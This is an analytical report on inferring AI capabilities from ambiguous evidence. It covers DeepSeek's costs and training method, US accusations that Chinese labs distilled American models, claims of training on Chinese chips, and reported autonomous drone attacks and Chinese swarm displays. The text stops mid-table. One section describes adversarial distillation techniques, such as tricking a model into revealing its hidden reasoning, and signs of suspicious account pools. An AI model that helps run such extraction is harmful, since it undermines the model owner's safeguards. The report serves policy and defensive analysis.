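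V3 was still cheap to train. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) compares it with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which took 30.84 million chip hours, about 11 times as many as V3, and performed no better. Much of the difference probably comes from V3's design, which uses only some of its parameters for each token, while Llama uses all 405 billion. According to Patel and colleagues, Anthropic spent tens of millions of dollars training Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which DeepSeek compared with V3. These comparisons are fair because they are between training runs. Comparing DeepSeek's $5.6 million with the billions that American companies raise from investors is misleading, because those billions also pay for research, staff, data centers and future models.

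### How many chips DeepSeek had

Patel and colleagues estimated that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 Nvidia chips of the H100's generation. They believed that about 10,000 were H800s, about 10,000 were H100s, and many of the rest were the weaker H20s. They estimated that DeepSeek's servers cost about $1.6 billion, plus $944 million to operate.

Some readers then took $1.6 billion as the true price of the model. TechSpot presented the estimate as the "true costs" behind the $5.6 million. But DeepSeek and High-Flyer share those servers and use them for trading, research and serving customers as well as training. The 2,048 chips that DeepSeek reported for V3 would be about 4% of the estimated fleet of 50,000. The estimate therefore doesn't show that DeepSeek lied about V3, though it does contradict the popular story that R1 was a hedge fund's side project.

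### From underestimating DeepSeek to overestimating it

On Monday 27 January, Nvidia's share price fell nearly 17%, erasing about $600 billion of its market value, a record one-day loss. Investors reasoned that if a Chinese start-up could match American models with a few weaker chips, American companies had little need to buy so many expensive ones. The White House said the National Security Council was reviewing the implications, and the Navy told its members not to use DeepSeek's technology.

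*DeepSeek* (Froman, 2025), a collection of expert comments that the Council on Foreign Relations published that Friday, shows how quickly people drew opposite policy conclusions from the same model. Rush Doshi, a fellow at the council, described two camps. One believed that DeepSeek had secretly used advanced chips and concluded that export controls still mattered. The other believed that the company had innovated or found ways around the controls and concluded that they were a mistake. Doshi thought it was too early to loosen them.

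Patel and colleagues thought the public was overreacting to a normal fall in costs. They cited estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of four every year. V3 beat OpenAI's GPT-4o, which was already seven months old. Google had also released a cheaper reasoning model a month before R1. It did better than R1 on the three benchmarks Google reported, but hardly anyone outside the industry noticed.

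Later results support them on this point. If DeepSeek had made large amounts of compute unnecessary, it should have kept up with or passed the American companies. Fifteen months later, CAISI found DeepSeek's V4 Pro about eight months behind. Before R1 came out, DeepSeek's chief executive had said that the company's problem was bans on advanced chips and had never been money.

Officials made a false-negative error in December 2024 when they failed to see that a Chinese lab was about to match o1. By late January, many investors and commentators had made a false-positive error, believing that China could build the best AI for a few million dollars.

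### What DeepSeek disclosed in September 2025

Eight months after the sell-off, *Nature* published a peer-reviewed version of *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which gave the cost of turning V3 into R1 for the first time. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reported that this cost was $294,000, on top of the roughly $6 million for V3. At $2 an hour, $294,000 would buy 147,000 chip hours, about 5% of what V3 took. Patel and colleagues had claimed in January that DeepSeek deliberately left out R1's compute because the figure would reveal how many chips it had. The published figure doesn't support that claim, unless it too omits large costs such as failed experiments.

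The paper also explains the method. DeepSeek gave V3's base version mathematics, coding and logic problems whose answers a computer can check. For each problem, the model wrote 16 answers. The program scored each one, mostly on whether the final result was right, and compared it with the rest of the group:

advantage = (score − group average) ÷ standard deviation of the group's scores

If 4 of the 16 answers are right and a right answer scores 1, each right answer has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The training makes answers like the right ones more likely and answers like the wrong ones less likely. During this training, an experimental version called R1-Zero improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on a well-known mathematics competition. For R1 itself, DeepSeek added thousands of examples of readable reasoning and further rounds of training.

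R1-Zero learned to reason without examples of another model's reasoning, which is good evidence for an algorithmic advance. In Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models*, Subbarao Kambhampati, who reviewed the paper for *Nature*, said that DeepSeek "basically showed its hand", so others could verify the method. But reviewers cannot tell from the method where all of the base model's training data came from. DeepSeek's researchers said that R1's success did not depend on training on rivals' outputs, but American companies and agencies disagree.

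### How developers copy a model by asking it questions

Distillation is common and often legal. Google distills its large Gemini models into cheaper ones, and DeepSeek improved V3 with answers from one of its own R1 models. The dispute is about companies that distill a competitor's model against its terms of service.

*Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a study from the Center for a New American Security, describes four ways a developer can use a stronger model to train a weaker one. The developer can have the stronger model write new training examples, or trick it into revealing the step-by-step reasoning that its owner hides. The stronger model can also remove errors and duplicates from a dataset, or grade the weaker model's attempts at tasks that are hard to check, such as translating a large program into another language. The developer never gets the stronger model's weights and still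 has to train its own model.

The best evidence of distillation comes from access logs, which record who sent requests to a model and when. *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (Toner, 2026) summarizes a report from Anthropic that the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax used more than 24,000 accounts for over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. During its campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release.

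CNAS cites an estimate that the 16 million exchanges amounted to 150 to 400 billion tokens. It compares this with the 6.4 billion tokens of examples that Epoch AI thinks DeepSeek used in one stage of R1's training, and writes that each company's share would be larger "by orders of magnitude". That is an exaggeration, because equal shares would be about 8 to 21 times the R1 figure. That would still be a lot of data, if the companies used all of it.

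Heavy traffic can also have other causes. American agencies advise companies to look for accounts that run day and night, pools of accounts that behave alike, and new subscriptions that reach their limits immediately, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026). A business that resells access to thousands of customers could produce all of these patterns. In September 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek and Moonshot AI of passing some of their own users' requests to Claude, The Korea Times reported. That would be a different offense and produce a lot of traffic even if neither company trained on the answers. The content of the requests therefore matters more than their number. It is much harder to find an innocent explanation for thousands of accounts using the same template to request step-by-step solutions.

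### The American accusation of September 2026

In a memo of 23 April 2026, the White House accused mainly Chinese groups of "industrial-scale campaigns" to distill American models. China's embassy called this "pure slander", according to PC Gamer. On 8 September, the NSA, CISA and FBI named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), and said the Chinese government probably knew about the campaigns. They also called DeepSeek's $5.6 million cost figure misleading because it leaves out the true cost of data obtained by distillation.

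The agencies concluded from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation is "the critical core" of these companies' development. The logs may well show that the companies collected a great deal of data, but the amount of data doesn't show how much it improved their models. Toner, who leads a Georgetown University research center and once served on OpenAI's board, had told the Senate in April that there was strong evidence of distillation, but she thought it was unlikely to be the only, or even the main, reason Chinese companies follow so closely.

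The agencies' account of R1 also has a problem with dates, because most of the 12 American models that DeepSeek allegedly distilled to train R1 and V3 came out too late to explain how it matched o1 in January 2025. The agencies' list includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released that August, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September. Only some of the GPT-4 models on the list are old enough. The agencies may mean later updates to R1 and V3 that DeepSeek released under the same names, but that would still leave the January result unexplained by most of the list.

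The Korea Times reported that Beijing rejected the accusations as unfounded, said that many AI companies use distillation, and accused the United States of seeking a monopoly. Many companies do use distillation, but that doesn't answer the charge that the accused companies used false accounts to do it. xAI, an American company, has done something similar. Elon Musk admitted in court that it had used OpenAI's outputs in training, according to Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns*.

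### Copied quirks and uneven skills

Without access to the logs, analysts have to look for traces of distillation in the finished model. It may repeat phrases that another model uses often, or even identify itself as that model. Soon after V3 came out, users found that it sometimes called itself ChatGPT. DeepSeek might have trained it on ChatGPT's answers, but the web contains many ChatGPT conversations, and any developer that collects web text will pick some up. It would be far better evidence if a rival's model showed a quirk that an American company had planted only in its answers to suspicious accounts, since the model could hardly have learned it anywhere else.

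The uneven skills of Chinese models are weaker evidence of distillation. Distillation could cause them if practical skills are easier to copy than abstract reasoning, but CNAS accepts that the pattern is "equally consistent" with Chinese developers focusing limited resources on useful skills, which implies a likelihood ratio of about 1.

The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* offers a more specific hypothesis for why Kimi K3 did much worse than American models at hacking. The three agencies say Moonshot AI trained it on a significant amount of data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Anthropic blocks requests for advanced hacking help, so Moonshot AI could have copied Claude's general skills without getting many examples of hacking.

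This hypothesis is plausible but unproven. Moonshot AI may simply have put little effort into hacking. Anthropic launched Fable 5 only about five weeks before Kimi K3 came out, which gave Moonshot time to use Fable 5's answers in the last stages of training but not for much more. Z.ai's record doesn't fit the hypothesis very well. The agencies accuse it of distilling GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, yet its GLM-5.3 improved greatly at writing attack code. The hypothesis would gain support if Kimi K3 also did badly in other subjects that Anthropic blocks and well in closely related ones that it allows.

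### How far behind China would be without distillation

In the Freeman Spogli Institute's *Anthropic, OpenAI, and the New Frontier of Artificial Intelligence in National Security*, Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security policy, put the American lead over China at six to nine months and guessed that it would be about 18 months without distillation. Sasha Baker, who has the same job at OpenAI, estimated about six months and agreed that distillation helps, but said China's talented researchers would have very capable models without it. Both companies want the government to act against distillation, so Baker's concession about China's researchers is probably more informative than Chhabra's 18-month guess.

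A proper test would require training the same Chinese model twice, with and without the distilled data. CNAS points out that outsiders have neither the base model nor the data, and that the experiment would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Cutting off access would provide a cheaper clue. If American companies blocked most of the suspicious accounts and the Chinese models' lag grew over the following year, distillation would look important. If the lag stayed the same, analysts should suspect that they had overrated distillation, or that the Chinese companies had found another way to get access.

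### Claims of training on Chinese chips

In June 2026, Meituan, a Chinese company best known for food delivery, said it had trained LongCat 2.0 on more than 50,000 Chinese chips. The model uses only about 48 billion parameters per token, though its total of 1.6 trillion makes it sound like a rival to the largest American models. For Meituan's 35 trillion training tokens, the formula above gives about 10²⁵ operations. Using every parameter for each token would have taken about 33 times as many.

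Cunningham tested whether the claim was possible. Meituan said its chips had less memory than Nvidia's H800, which rules out Huawei's newer chips and suggests the older Ascend 910B or something similar. Cunningham assumed that the chips ran at 30% of their rated speed, as Huawei has reported for a smaller training run, and allowed for breakdowns. On those assumptions, the training would take 50,000 chips about 33 days.

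Meituan's claim is therefore feasible and internally consistent, but the model would look the same if Meituan had used other hardware. At the same 30% efficiency, about 6,400 H100s running without interruption could do the work in 60 days. Companies also have reasons to overstate their use of Chinese chips. Training on them is good publicity in China, and a company that had used smuggled Nvidia chips could hardly say so. The White House's science adviser has accused Moonshot AI, for example, of having access to Nvidia's restricted GB300 chips.

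Meituan could make its claim much more convincing by publishing how long the run took, what share of the chips' maximum speed it achieved and how often the chips failed. Cunningham lists all three as missing. Delivery records for 50,000 chips would help too. The best evidence would come from letting outside engineers watch Meituan repeat a few days of the training on the same machines. Meituan's claim would also be more likely to be true if other companies trained similar models on the same chips.

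If the claim is true, Meituan would have shown that Chinese companies can complete a very large training run without Nvidia, which many people doubted, though doing so took many chips and a lot of engineering work. It wouldn't show that Chinese chips can produce a leading model, because independent tests put LongCat around the level of Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, a small, cheap model.

The confusion over DeepSeek's V4 comes from the word "training", which covers several stages. Huawei said its chips would support V4, and Reuters reported that DeepSeek had used them for some of the training. In the long first stage, a model learns from trillions of tokens. In later stages, it mostly writes and grades practice answers, which is closer to inference, and Huawei's chips are fairly good at inference. Cunningham estimates that one GB300 does the work of about three of Huawei's newer chips in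 inference but eight to ten in training. According to a leaked transcript, DeepSeek's founder told investors that the company had about 16,000 Huawei chips. Cunningham concludes that these could serve DeepSeek's customers and do much of the later training, but finds no proof that DeepSeek used them for the first stage.

The number format used to train a model can sometimes rule out a chip. DeepSeek trains its models with 8-bit floating-point numbers, which Huawei's 910C cannot process directly but its newer 950 series can. A claim that DeepSeek had trained such a model from scratch on 910Cs would need a good explanation.

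### Telling the four explanations apart

There is strong evidence that DeepSeek used a better training method for the original R1, and the company probably had far more chips than the $5.6 million figure suggested. DeepSeek may also have distilled American models, but the public evidence doesn't show how much this helped. Tuning for tests was at most a small part of R1's success, because anyone could download the model and try it on new problems.

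Governments rarely have to choose only one policy, since the explanations overlap. Large-scale distillation still takes a lot of compute, as IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks* points out, so chip controls can limit it too. Relying on one explanation is risky, because officials who attribute everything to theft, for example, may miss the next Chinese innovation, just as they missed R1.

| Explanation | What it predicts | Evidence that separates it from the others | Policy it would support |
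|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic advance | The developer keeps improving without more chips or foreign models, and others who copy the method improve too | Outsiders repeat the method on known hardware with known data and get similar results | Prepare for rivals that need less compute; support research at home |
| Undisclosed compute | Progress slows if the developer loses its supply of chips or rented computing | Delivery records, rental contracts or insiders reveal more chips than the developer reported | Enforce export controls more strictly, including on smuggling and foreign rentals |
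| Distillation | The developer stays behind the model it copies, improves soon after foreign releases and slows down if it loses access | Access logs lead to the developer, and quirks planted in the answers appear in its next model | Check customers' identities and share warnings between AI companies |
| Heavy tuning for tests | The model does well on famous benchmarks and poorly on new tasks | Scores fall on held-out benchmarks and on new questions of the same kind | Pay for independent testing before spending money on a response |

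## Military displays, boasts and silence

No army publishes the software that flies its drones, so analysts can't download and test it as anyone could with R1. They judge a foreign army's progress with AI mostly from parades, television footage, sales brochures and officers' articles, and sometimes only from the absence of these. The people who produce this material usually know that foreigners are watching.

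### Messages and indices

Robert Jervis, an American political scientist, divided such evidence into messages and indices in his 1970 book *The Logic of Images in International Relations*. A message is something a state chooses to send, such as a speech or a boast, and a bluffing government can send it as easily as an honest one. An index is evidence that, according to *Robert Jervis Illuminating the Dilemmas of International Politics*, is either too hard to fake or too closely tied to what the state is. Jervis called messages "signals", a narrower term than "capability signal", which covers both messages and indices.

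Most AI evidence is hard to fake in one respect and easy to manipulate in another:

| Evidence | Message or index? | What is hard to fake | What the observed party still controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company announcement | Message | Very little | Which results to mention |
| Open-weight model | Index | The model is at least this good | Whether a better one stays private |
| Working data center | Index | The power supply and cooling | What the computers do |
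| Parade or fly-past | Some of each | Some of the equipment exists | How much there seems to be |
| Filmed demonstration | Mostly message | The hardware moves | The script, the editing and the number of attempts |
| Specialist article | Some of each | Details that colleagues could check | What censors and editors allow |

People also disagree about which evidence is hard to fake. The political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo argues that observers' biases and their organizations' interests influence which indicators of an adversary's intentions they believe. She therefore expects political leaders and intelligence agencies to believe different indicators.

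### The bombers of July 1955

A fly-past can mislead observers even though it seems hard to fake, since a country can't fly bombers it hasn't built. In July 1955, Western attachés in Moscow watched a formation of ten M-4s, a new Soviet heavy bomber, and then a formation of 18, and counted 28 aircraft. By the usual account, the first ten had turned around out of sight and come back with eight more, so the observers had seen only 18 aircraft.

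American intelligence concluded that the M-4 was in full production. Within about a year, official estimates projected several hundred Soviet heavy bombers by around 1960. The Soviet Union built only about a hundred M-4s in all.

The trick accounts for only ten of the imaginary aircraft. Analysts added the rest by assuming that the factories would keep raising output and that Moscow wanted a large bomber fleet to attack the United States. But the M-4 lacked the range to bomb most of the United States and return, and Soviet leaders were turning to missiles. The estimates fell after American U-2 spy planes began photographing Soviet airfields in 1956 and found far fewer bombers than expected.

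The bomber's existence was hard to fake, but the number of bombers that appeared was meant to send a message. Observers of an AI weapon have a harder job than the attachés had, because even an accurate count of drones doesn't show who or what is steering them.

### Why autonomy is hard to see

A film of 50 drones hitting a group of trucks could look the same under three different methods of control. Each drone may have a human pilot who watches through its camera. All 50 may be following routes programmed the day before, as in a light show. Or they may be a cooperating swarm, in which the drones share sensor data and divide the targets among themselves.

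An observer can tell them apart only by disturbing the drones, or by seeing somebody else do so. They would typically respond like this:

| Disturbance | Human pilots | Programmed routes | Cooperating swarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Somebody jams the link to the operators | The attack fails | The attack continues | The attack continues |
| The trucks move after launch | The drones follow | The drones hit empty ground | The drones follow |
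| Defenders shoot down ten drones | Pilots choose new targets | Some trucks escape | Other drones take over |

Jamming the drones' control link and moving the target trucks at the same time would be a good test of autonomy, because piloted and preprogrammed drones would both miss. But passing the test would not prove cooperation, since a single drone that locks onto a vehicle with its camera can also follow it without a link. To test for cooperation, the observer has to remove some drones and see whether the others change their behavior.

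Radio monitoring can also help, because a steady video link to the ground suggests human pilots. The lack of a link is harder to interpret. The drones could be flying programmed routes or operating as a swarm, or they could have pilots who control them through fiber-optic cables instead of radio.

### The Kargu-2 in Libya

The Kargu-2, made by the Turkish state-owned company STM, is a small drone that circles over an area, then dives into its target and explodes. The UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021), which monitors the arms embargo on the country, reported that forces allied with the government in Tripoli had used such weapons against the troops of the eastern commander Khalifa Haftar.

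The STM Kargu-2 drone became famous because of two sentences in the panel's 548-page report. The panel wrote that drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had hunted down supply convoys and retreating soldiers. It added that the autonomous weapons were programmed to attack without needing a data link to an operator.

The panel's "or" leaves open which weapon hit which target. The panel did not write that a Kargu-2 had killed anyone, or that any particular attack had taken place without a data link to an operator. It gave no date for the attacks and no source for its claim about programming, though it cited a confidential source in the next sentence for a jamming system. The Tripoli government announced its offensive on 27 March 2020, and in its list of embargo violations the panel dated its identification of the Kargu-2 to 27 May.

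Journalists noticed the passage in May 2021. Axios' *The age of killer robots may have already begun* (2021) said it was unclear whether any soldiers had died, but that the panel implied they had. Connecticut Public (2021) placed the weapon's "wartime debut" in a skirmish in March 2020, then noted that the panel had not explicitly reported a death. George Mason University's *Autonomous weapons aren't science fiction* (2021) said the panel had found that the drone contributed to casualties, which went further than the panel had. In the same article, the researcher Zachary Kallenborn, who had helped bring the case to public attention, said nobody knew whether anyone had used the drone autonomously against people. The headlines left out most of these caveats.

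STM's statements don't settle the matter. The company had advertised that the drone could use AI to attack autonomously. After the uproar, its chief executive denied that the drone attacked targets that way and said an operator has to press a button, EurAsian Times reported. Al-Monitor's *Turkish drone sets international buzz over killer robots* (2021) reported that Turkish military sources confirmed the drone had been in action in Libya but denied that AI had chosen its targets. STM had a commercial reason to advertise autonomy and a legal and political reason to deny it. Both of its statements could also be true, if the drone had an autonomous mode that nobody in Libya switched on.

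*Libya's UAV Strike Should Galvanize Efforts to Do Something About Autonomous Weapons*, from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), takes a plausible middle position. The drones could probably pick out moving objects in video, and perhaps tell people from cars, but could not set priorities or change tactics. If they only locked onto a target and followed it, they were closer to a heat-seeking missile than to a robot soldier. Part of the dispute is therefore about what "autonomous" means, which more evidence from Libya would not settle. UNIDIR also warns that even taking such a drone apart won't always show what it can do.

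A similar claim came from Ukraine in June 2026, in a report based on the account of Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone developer. In about mid-2024, ten drones near the town of Chasiv Yar reportedly cut their communications link, searched for Russian soldiers and killed them without human approval. Ukraine has not confirmed the report, and its official policy forbids using AI in the last stage of an attack. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) suggests that, if the report is true, this would be the first publicly reported use of fully autonomous weapons against people in combat, which implies that the Libyan case is still not established. The attacks of most interest to analysts are also the hardest to check, because drones without a link may leave no video or operator's log.

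### China's televised swarms

Chinese state television has shown several drone swarms. In January 2026 the broadcaster CCTV covered tests by the National University of Defense Technology, a military university, and said one soldier could control more than 200 drones, according to NDTV's *Chinese Army Showcases 200-Drone Swarm Controlled By Single Operator*.

SlashGear's *China's New Drone Swarm System Allegedly Controls Over 90 Aircraft* describes footage of a system called Atlas, which CCTV showed on 25 March. Three similar-looking targets stood in a strike zone. Atlas reportedly scouted the zone, identified the command vehicle among the targets and launched drones that hit the targets. Each launch vehicle reportedly carries 48 drones, and one Atlas command vehicle can manage 96.

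The film is decent evidence that the launcher works and the drones can hit something, but much weaker evidence that software identified the command vehicle. Engineers could have given the drones its position in advance, or trained the software on those three targets, and the film would look the same. Viewers also don't know how many earlier attempts failed. The number of drones per operator adds little evidence, because entertainment companies fly thousands of programmed drones from one computer. As SlashGear points out, everything outsiders know about Atlas comes from Chinese state media and experts close to the state.

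The January tests sound more informative. A researcher from the university told CCTV that the drones had kept planning their own routes and searching under electronic interference. Such interference can distinguish autonomous drones from remotely controlled ones. But the university also chose the interference, and an enemy would use a different kind.

The Atlas launcher carries the logo of China Electronics Technology Group Corporation (CETC), a state-owned arms company. In September one of CETC's own institutes warned that, for drone swarms, "looking impressive is not the same as being combat-effective" (Liang, 2026, *Drone swarm tech valued by both defense and civilian sectors*). CETC may have wanted to distinguish its products from light shows, but its criteria are sensible. They include whether a swarm can survive, understand its surroundings and make plans. The March film can't show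 whether Atlas would survive, because Atlas wasn't under fire.

### From a demonstration to a weapon in service

A successful demonstration shows that a few specialists can make a system work on a day they choose. An army has fielded a system when ordinary units own it, can repair it and can use it against an enemy who interferes. Analysts would look for the same type of vehicle at several bases, regular exercises by the same units and repeat orders for drones and spare parts.

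On the public evidence, Atlas seems to be somewhere in between. The launch vehicle first appeared in 2024 at the Zhuhai air show, where companies look for customers, and it still carried the maker's logo 16 months later. These details weakly suggest that it is a company's demonstration model. CETC wrote in September that China is speeding up its transition from isolated experiments and small demonstrations to systematic deployment, so the transition is presumably incomplete.

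Dismissing every display as propaganda leads analysts to miss real capabilities. In 2009 Robert Gates, then US defense secretary, said that China was projected to have no fifth-generation fighters, the newest stealthy kind, by 2020. China flew a prototype of one, the J-20, in January 2011. The flight was good evidence against the forecast, although China did not announce that the aircraft was in service until 2017. AI weapons could move from prototype to service faster. Small Wars Journal notes that an army can give drones it already owns new targeting abilities through a software update.

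An army may take longer to change how its officers make decisions. DroneXL's *China's PLA Studies Ukraine's Delta, but Its Officers Still Ask First* (November 2026) reported that writers in *PLA Daily*, the newspaper of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), thought drone warfare was too fast for China's chain of command. They pointed to Delta, a Ukrainian battlefield system, as an example to learn from. American analysts doubted that the Communist Party would let frontline officers decide for themselves. If the analysts are right, China could have an excellent drone swarm and still lose targets while its officers wait for permission to strike.

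### What Chinese military authors complain about

Chinese defense researchers writing in specialist journals are much gloomier about China's military AI than CCTV is. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) studied their articles because he kept hearing in Washington that China was catching up in military AI, but never found the evidence satisfactory.

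For *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, Bresnick (2024) searched a large Chinese database for articles from 2020 to 2022 that combined AI with weapons or deterrence. He read 130 relevant articles in full and focused on the 59 that discussed obstacles. PLA officers and researchers wrote 20 of these, defense-industry engineers and researchers wrote 16, and academics at civilian universities wrote 12. The other 11 mostly gave no affiliation. More than three-quarters of the 59 appeared in journals run by the PLA, the defense industry or other parts of the government.

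Most of the experts thought the United States was ahead. An article from a laboratory at Tsinghua University described China's military use of AI as "still in its infancy", which Bresnick thinks may be an exaggeration. Some authors worried that AI was too unreliable for battle and that its mistakes could start or escalate a war.

Many of their complaints are specific:

- Some units still keep data on paper, and different parts of the PLA don't share what they have.
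- China has not fought a war in more than four decades, so it has little combat data for training AI, and its exercises are less intense than real fighting.
- Jamming can cut the links between drones and their operators, and a swarm needs a more complicated network than a single remotely piloted drone.
- Chinese sensors are worse than the best foreign ones.
- The PLA lacks common standards for data and equipment, and nobody can test an autonomous weapon in every situation it might meet.

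The authors wrote these articles in Chinese for other specialists, and most of the articles are hard to find online, so they are not obviously messages to Washington. Some of the authors worked for the institutions behind the televised swarms. The National University of Defense Technology was the most common affiliation, and a CETC laboratory that works on data links was among the top three.

Writings aimed at colleagues can still be slanted. Bresnick warns that authors may not know about the newest secret systems and that those who do can't write about them. Censorship probably removes some criticism, which would make the PLA look better than it is. Some authors also have reason to exaggerate its weaknesses. The article on weak sensors, for example, came from the vice chairman of a sensor-industry association, who wanted the government to fund sensor companies.

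Bresnick's method also biases the results toward pessimism. He counted recommendations as evidence of weaknesses, reasonably assuming that open criticism of the PLA can damage a career. But a researcher who recommends better data links may only want to improve links that already work well. Several of his search terms also paired AI with nuclear weapons or "strategic stability", and people who write about those subjects are especially likely to discuss accidental war. So the study can't show how common worry about accidental war is among Chinese officers in general.

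The age of the articles is a more serious limitation. They predate the 2026 demonstrations by more than three years, and nearly all came out before the United States restricted chip exports in October 2022. Newer evidence is mixed. The *PLA Daily* writers were still worried about slow command in November 2026. But Cole McFaul, a colleague of Bresnick's, was surprised by "the sheer ambition" of the military AI projects in a more recent dataset, according to CSET, although ambition does not prove capability.

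The study is good evidence that Chinese experts saw these problems in 2020–22, and fairly good evidence that the problems existed. It is much weaker evidence about which country is ahead. Defense experts in both the United States and China often warn that the other country is winning. They can use such warnings to argue for more money, so the warnings would be common whichever country led. Bresnick himself writes for CEPA, a Washington think tank, that it is impossible to know which country is ahead in military AI.

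### Who gains from looking strong or weak

Arms companies gain from making their own weapons look advanced, and American defense start-ups can also gain from making China's look advanced. On the podcast *What China Thinks of Military AI with Sam Bresnick* (McBrien, Bresnick and Patja, 2024), Bresnick said that people at such start-ups often argue that China will overtake the United States unless the Pentagon spends far more on AI. They tend to cite Chinese spending, which is not the same as progress. A figure of $100 billion a year for all Chinese AI spending circulated in Washington, but CSET researchers found that the total was closer to $10 billion.

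Officials with targets to meet also have a reason to exaggerate. In 2017 Xi Jinping told the PLA to complete basic mechanization by 2020 and to speed up its adoption of AI. An officer responsible for part of such a plan would rather report a successful demonstration than explain a delay. Exaggerated reports can mislead the officer's own government as well as foreign analysts.

A state may prefer to look weak if it fears an attack on its AI projects. Arnold argues in AI Frontiers that China could rationally spread false information to understate its progress if it expected the United States to sabotage any project close to a breakthrough. Fear of tighter export controls can have the same effect, since an impressive Chinese model gives American politicians a reason to restrict more chips. But China might also want to look strong, to persuade Washington that the controls have failed and should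 be lifted. Analysts therefore can't assume that a government under export controls always hides its best work.

An admission that hurts the speaker is usually more informative than a claim that helps them, but whether an admission hurts depends on who makes it and to whom. An officer who complains about poor data in a specialist journal may be risking a promotion, while a company that makes the same complaint to a ministry may be asking for a contract.

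### When researchers stop publishing

In early 1942 Georgy Flyorov, a young Soviet physicist serving in the air force, looked through foreign journals in a library in Voronezh. Two years earlier he and a colleague had discovered that uranium atoms sometimes split on their own, and he wanted to see how scientists abroad had responded. He found almost nothing about fission, the splitting of atoms, because the leading American and British physicists had stopped publishing on it. In April he wrote to Stalin that the silence pointed to secret work on a bomb.

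Flyorov had reasoned correctly. American physicists had agreed in 1940 to hold back papers on fission, and both the United States and Britain were working toward a bomb. His letter may not have mattered much, because Soviet spies had already obtained British documents on the subject.

Silence was strong evidence in this case because physicists normally had good reason to publish. They had produced about a hundred papers on fission in 1939, were competing for credit, and had no customers who needed secrecy. The main innocent explanation was that the war had moved them to other work, such as radar. That could have reduced the number of fission papers, but it would not easily explain why a whole exciting field had gone quiet.

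Flyorov also inferred from the silence only that somebody was probably trying to build a bomb. Physicists did not achieve the first controlled chain reaction until December 1942, so anyone who concluded that April that America already had the weapon would have made a false positive, even if they had observed the silence accurately.

The same inference usually fails for AI companies, because secrecy is normal for them. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, its technical report left out the model's size, hardware and training data, citing competition and safety. OpenAI was selling access to the model by subscription, but a foreign reader who applied Flyorov's reasoning might have suspected a secret government project.

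Silence is stronger evidence of a secret state project when researchers rarely go quiet for other reasons. Suppose, as an illustration, that the initial probability of such a project is 5%, and that leading researchers go quiet in 90% of cases where one exists. If they go quiet in only 5% of cases where none exists, the likelihood ratio is 18, and silence raises the probability to about 49%. If they go quiet in 80% of those cases because companies keep their methods secret anyway, the ratio is about 1.1, and the probability rises only to 5.6%.

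Silence would be stronger evidence of a secret project if it came from university researchers, who have no commercial reason to withhold results. It would also be stronger if researchers at several competing institutions stopped publishing on the same narrow topic within a few months but continued publishing on related ones. Analysts would still have to rule out a common cause, such as a new government rule on publication. A government that knows Flyorov's story can also tell its scientists to keep publishing harmless papers, so steady publication doesn't prove that no secret project exists.

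A lack of military displays can be just as ambiguous. An army that wants to deter an enemy has to show its weapons, so if China never showed a drone swarm, that would be modest evidence that it didn't have a good one. But a hacking tool works best when the victim doesn't know about the flaw it uses, and a public demonstration would prompt the victim to fix that flaw, so an army that never boasts about AI hacking tools may have none or may have excellent ones.

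## How analysts reason and whether structured methods help

An analyst who can't tell whether a silent army is weak or strong still has to write an assessment, and usually relies on expectations to do it. Those expectations are often reasonable, but they can lead the analyst to treat evidence that fits several explanations as proof of one.

### How ambiguity turns into alarm

Many false positives begin when an analyst settles early on one explanation. Someone who decides that a chip stockpile is for a secret project will look for signs of that project. New buildings and researchers who say little about their work will seem to confirm it, although both would also be consistent with a cloud service.

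Analysts also tend to assume that a rival shares their own goals, an error called mirror imaging. Several American companies say they want to build superintelligence, so an American analyst may assume that a giant Chinese data center serves the same aim. The Chinese government may want the data center mainly to provide cheap computing for businesses, which is its stated goal.

Worst-case reasoning is harder to criticize, because a government should consider how much harm would follow if it missed a real project. But that harm should affect how probable a project must be before the government acts, not the analyst's estimate of the probability. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 14% chance that a secret project exists but writes 50% to be safe. If a minister then applies a low threshold because a miss would be terrible, they have counted the harm of a miss twice.

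The confidence a report expresses can also change as it passes to more senior readers. *Value of Precision* (2017) gives the example of a military review of the plan for the 1961 Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba. The reviewers put the chance of success at 30%, but the Joint Chiefs of Staff told President Kennedy in writing only that the plan had "a fair chance". Kennedy thought the odds were favorable, although the review's author had meant "not too good" by that phrase.

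The same habits can produce false negatives. In *Myth of the AI Oracle*, Brenner (2026) recalls that CIA analysts wrongly concluded in 1962 that the Soviet Union had not put offensive missiles in Cuba, because it had never done anything like it. In 1973, Israel's military intelligence chief was certain that Egypt would not risk crossing the Suez Canal, despite ample evidence that it was about to.

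### Iraq's aluminum tubes

In March 2001, American intelligence learned that Iraq was trying to buy large numbers of tubes made of a strong aluminum alloy called 7075-T6. The tubes could be used as rotors in gas centrifuges, which spin uranium gas at high speed to make material for nuclear bombs. They could also be used as the bodies of small artillery rockets like the 81-millimeter Nasser 81, which Iraq already made.

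The most detailed public account is the WMD Commission's *Case Study* of 2005, from a panel that President Bush appointed to find out why the agencies had been wrong about Iraq. Together with two other sources, it allows a comparison of the two explanations:

| Feature | If the tubes were for centrifuges | If the tubes were for rockets |
|---|---|---|
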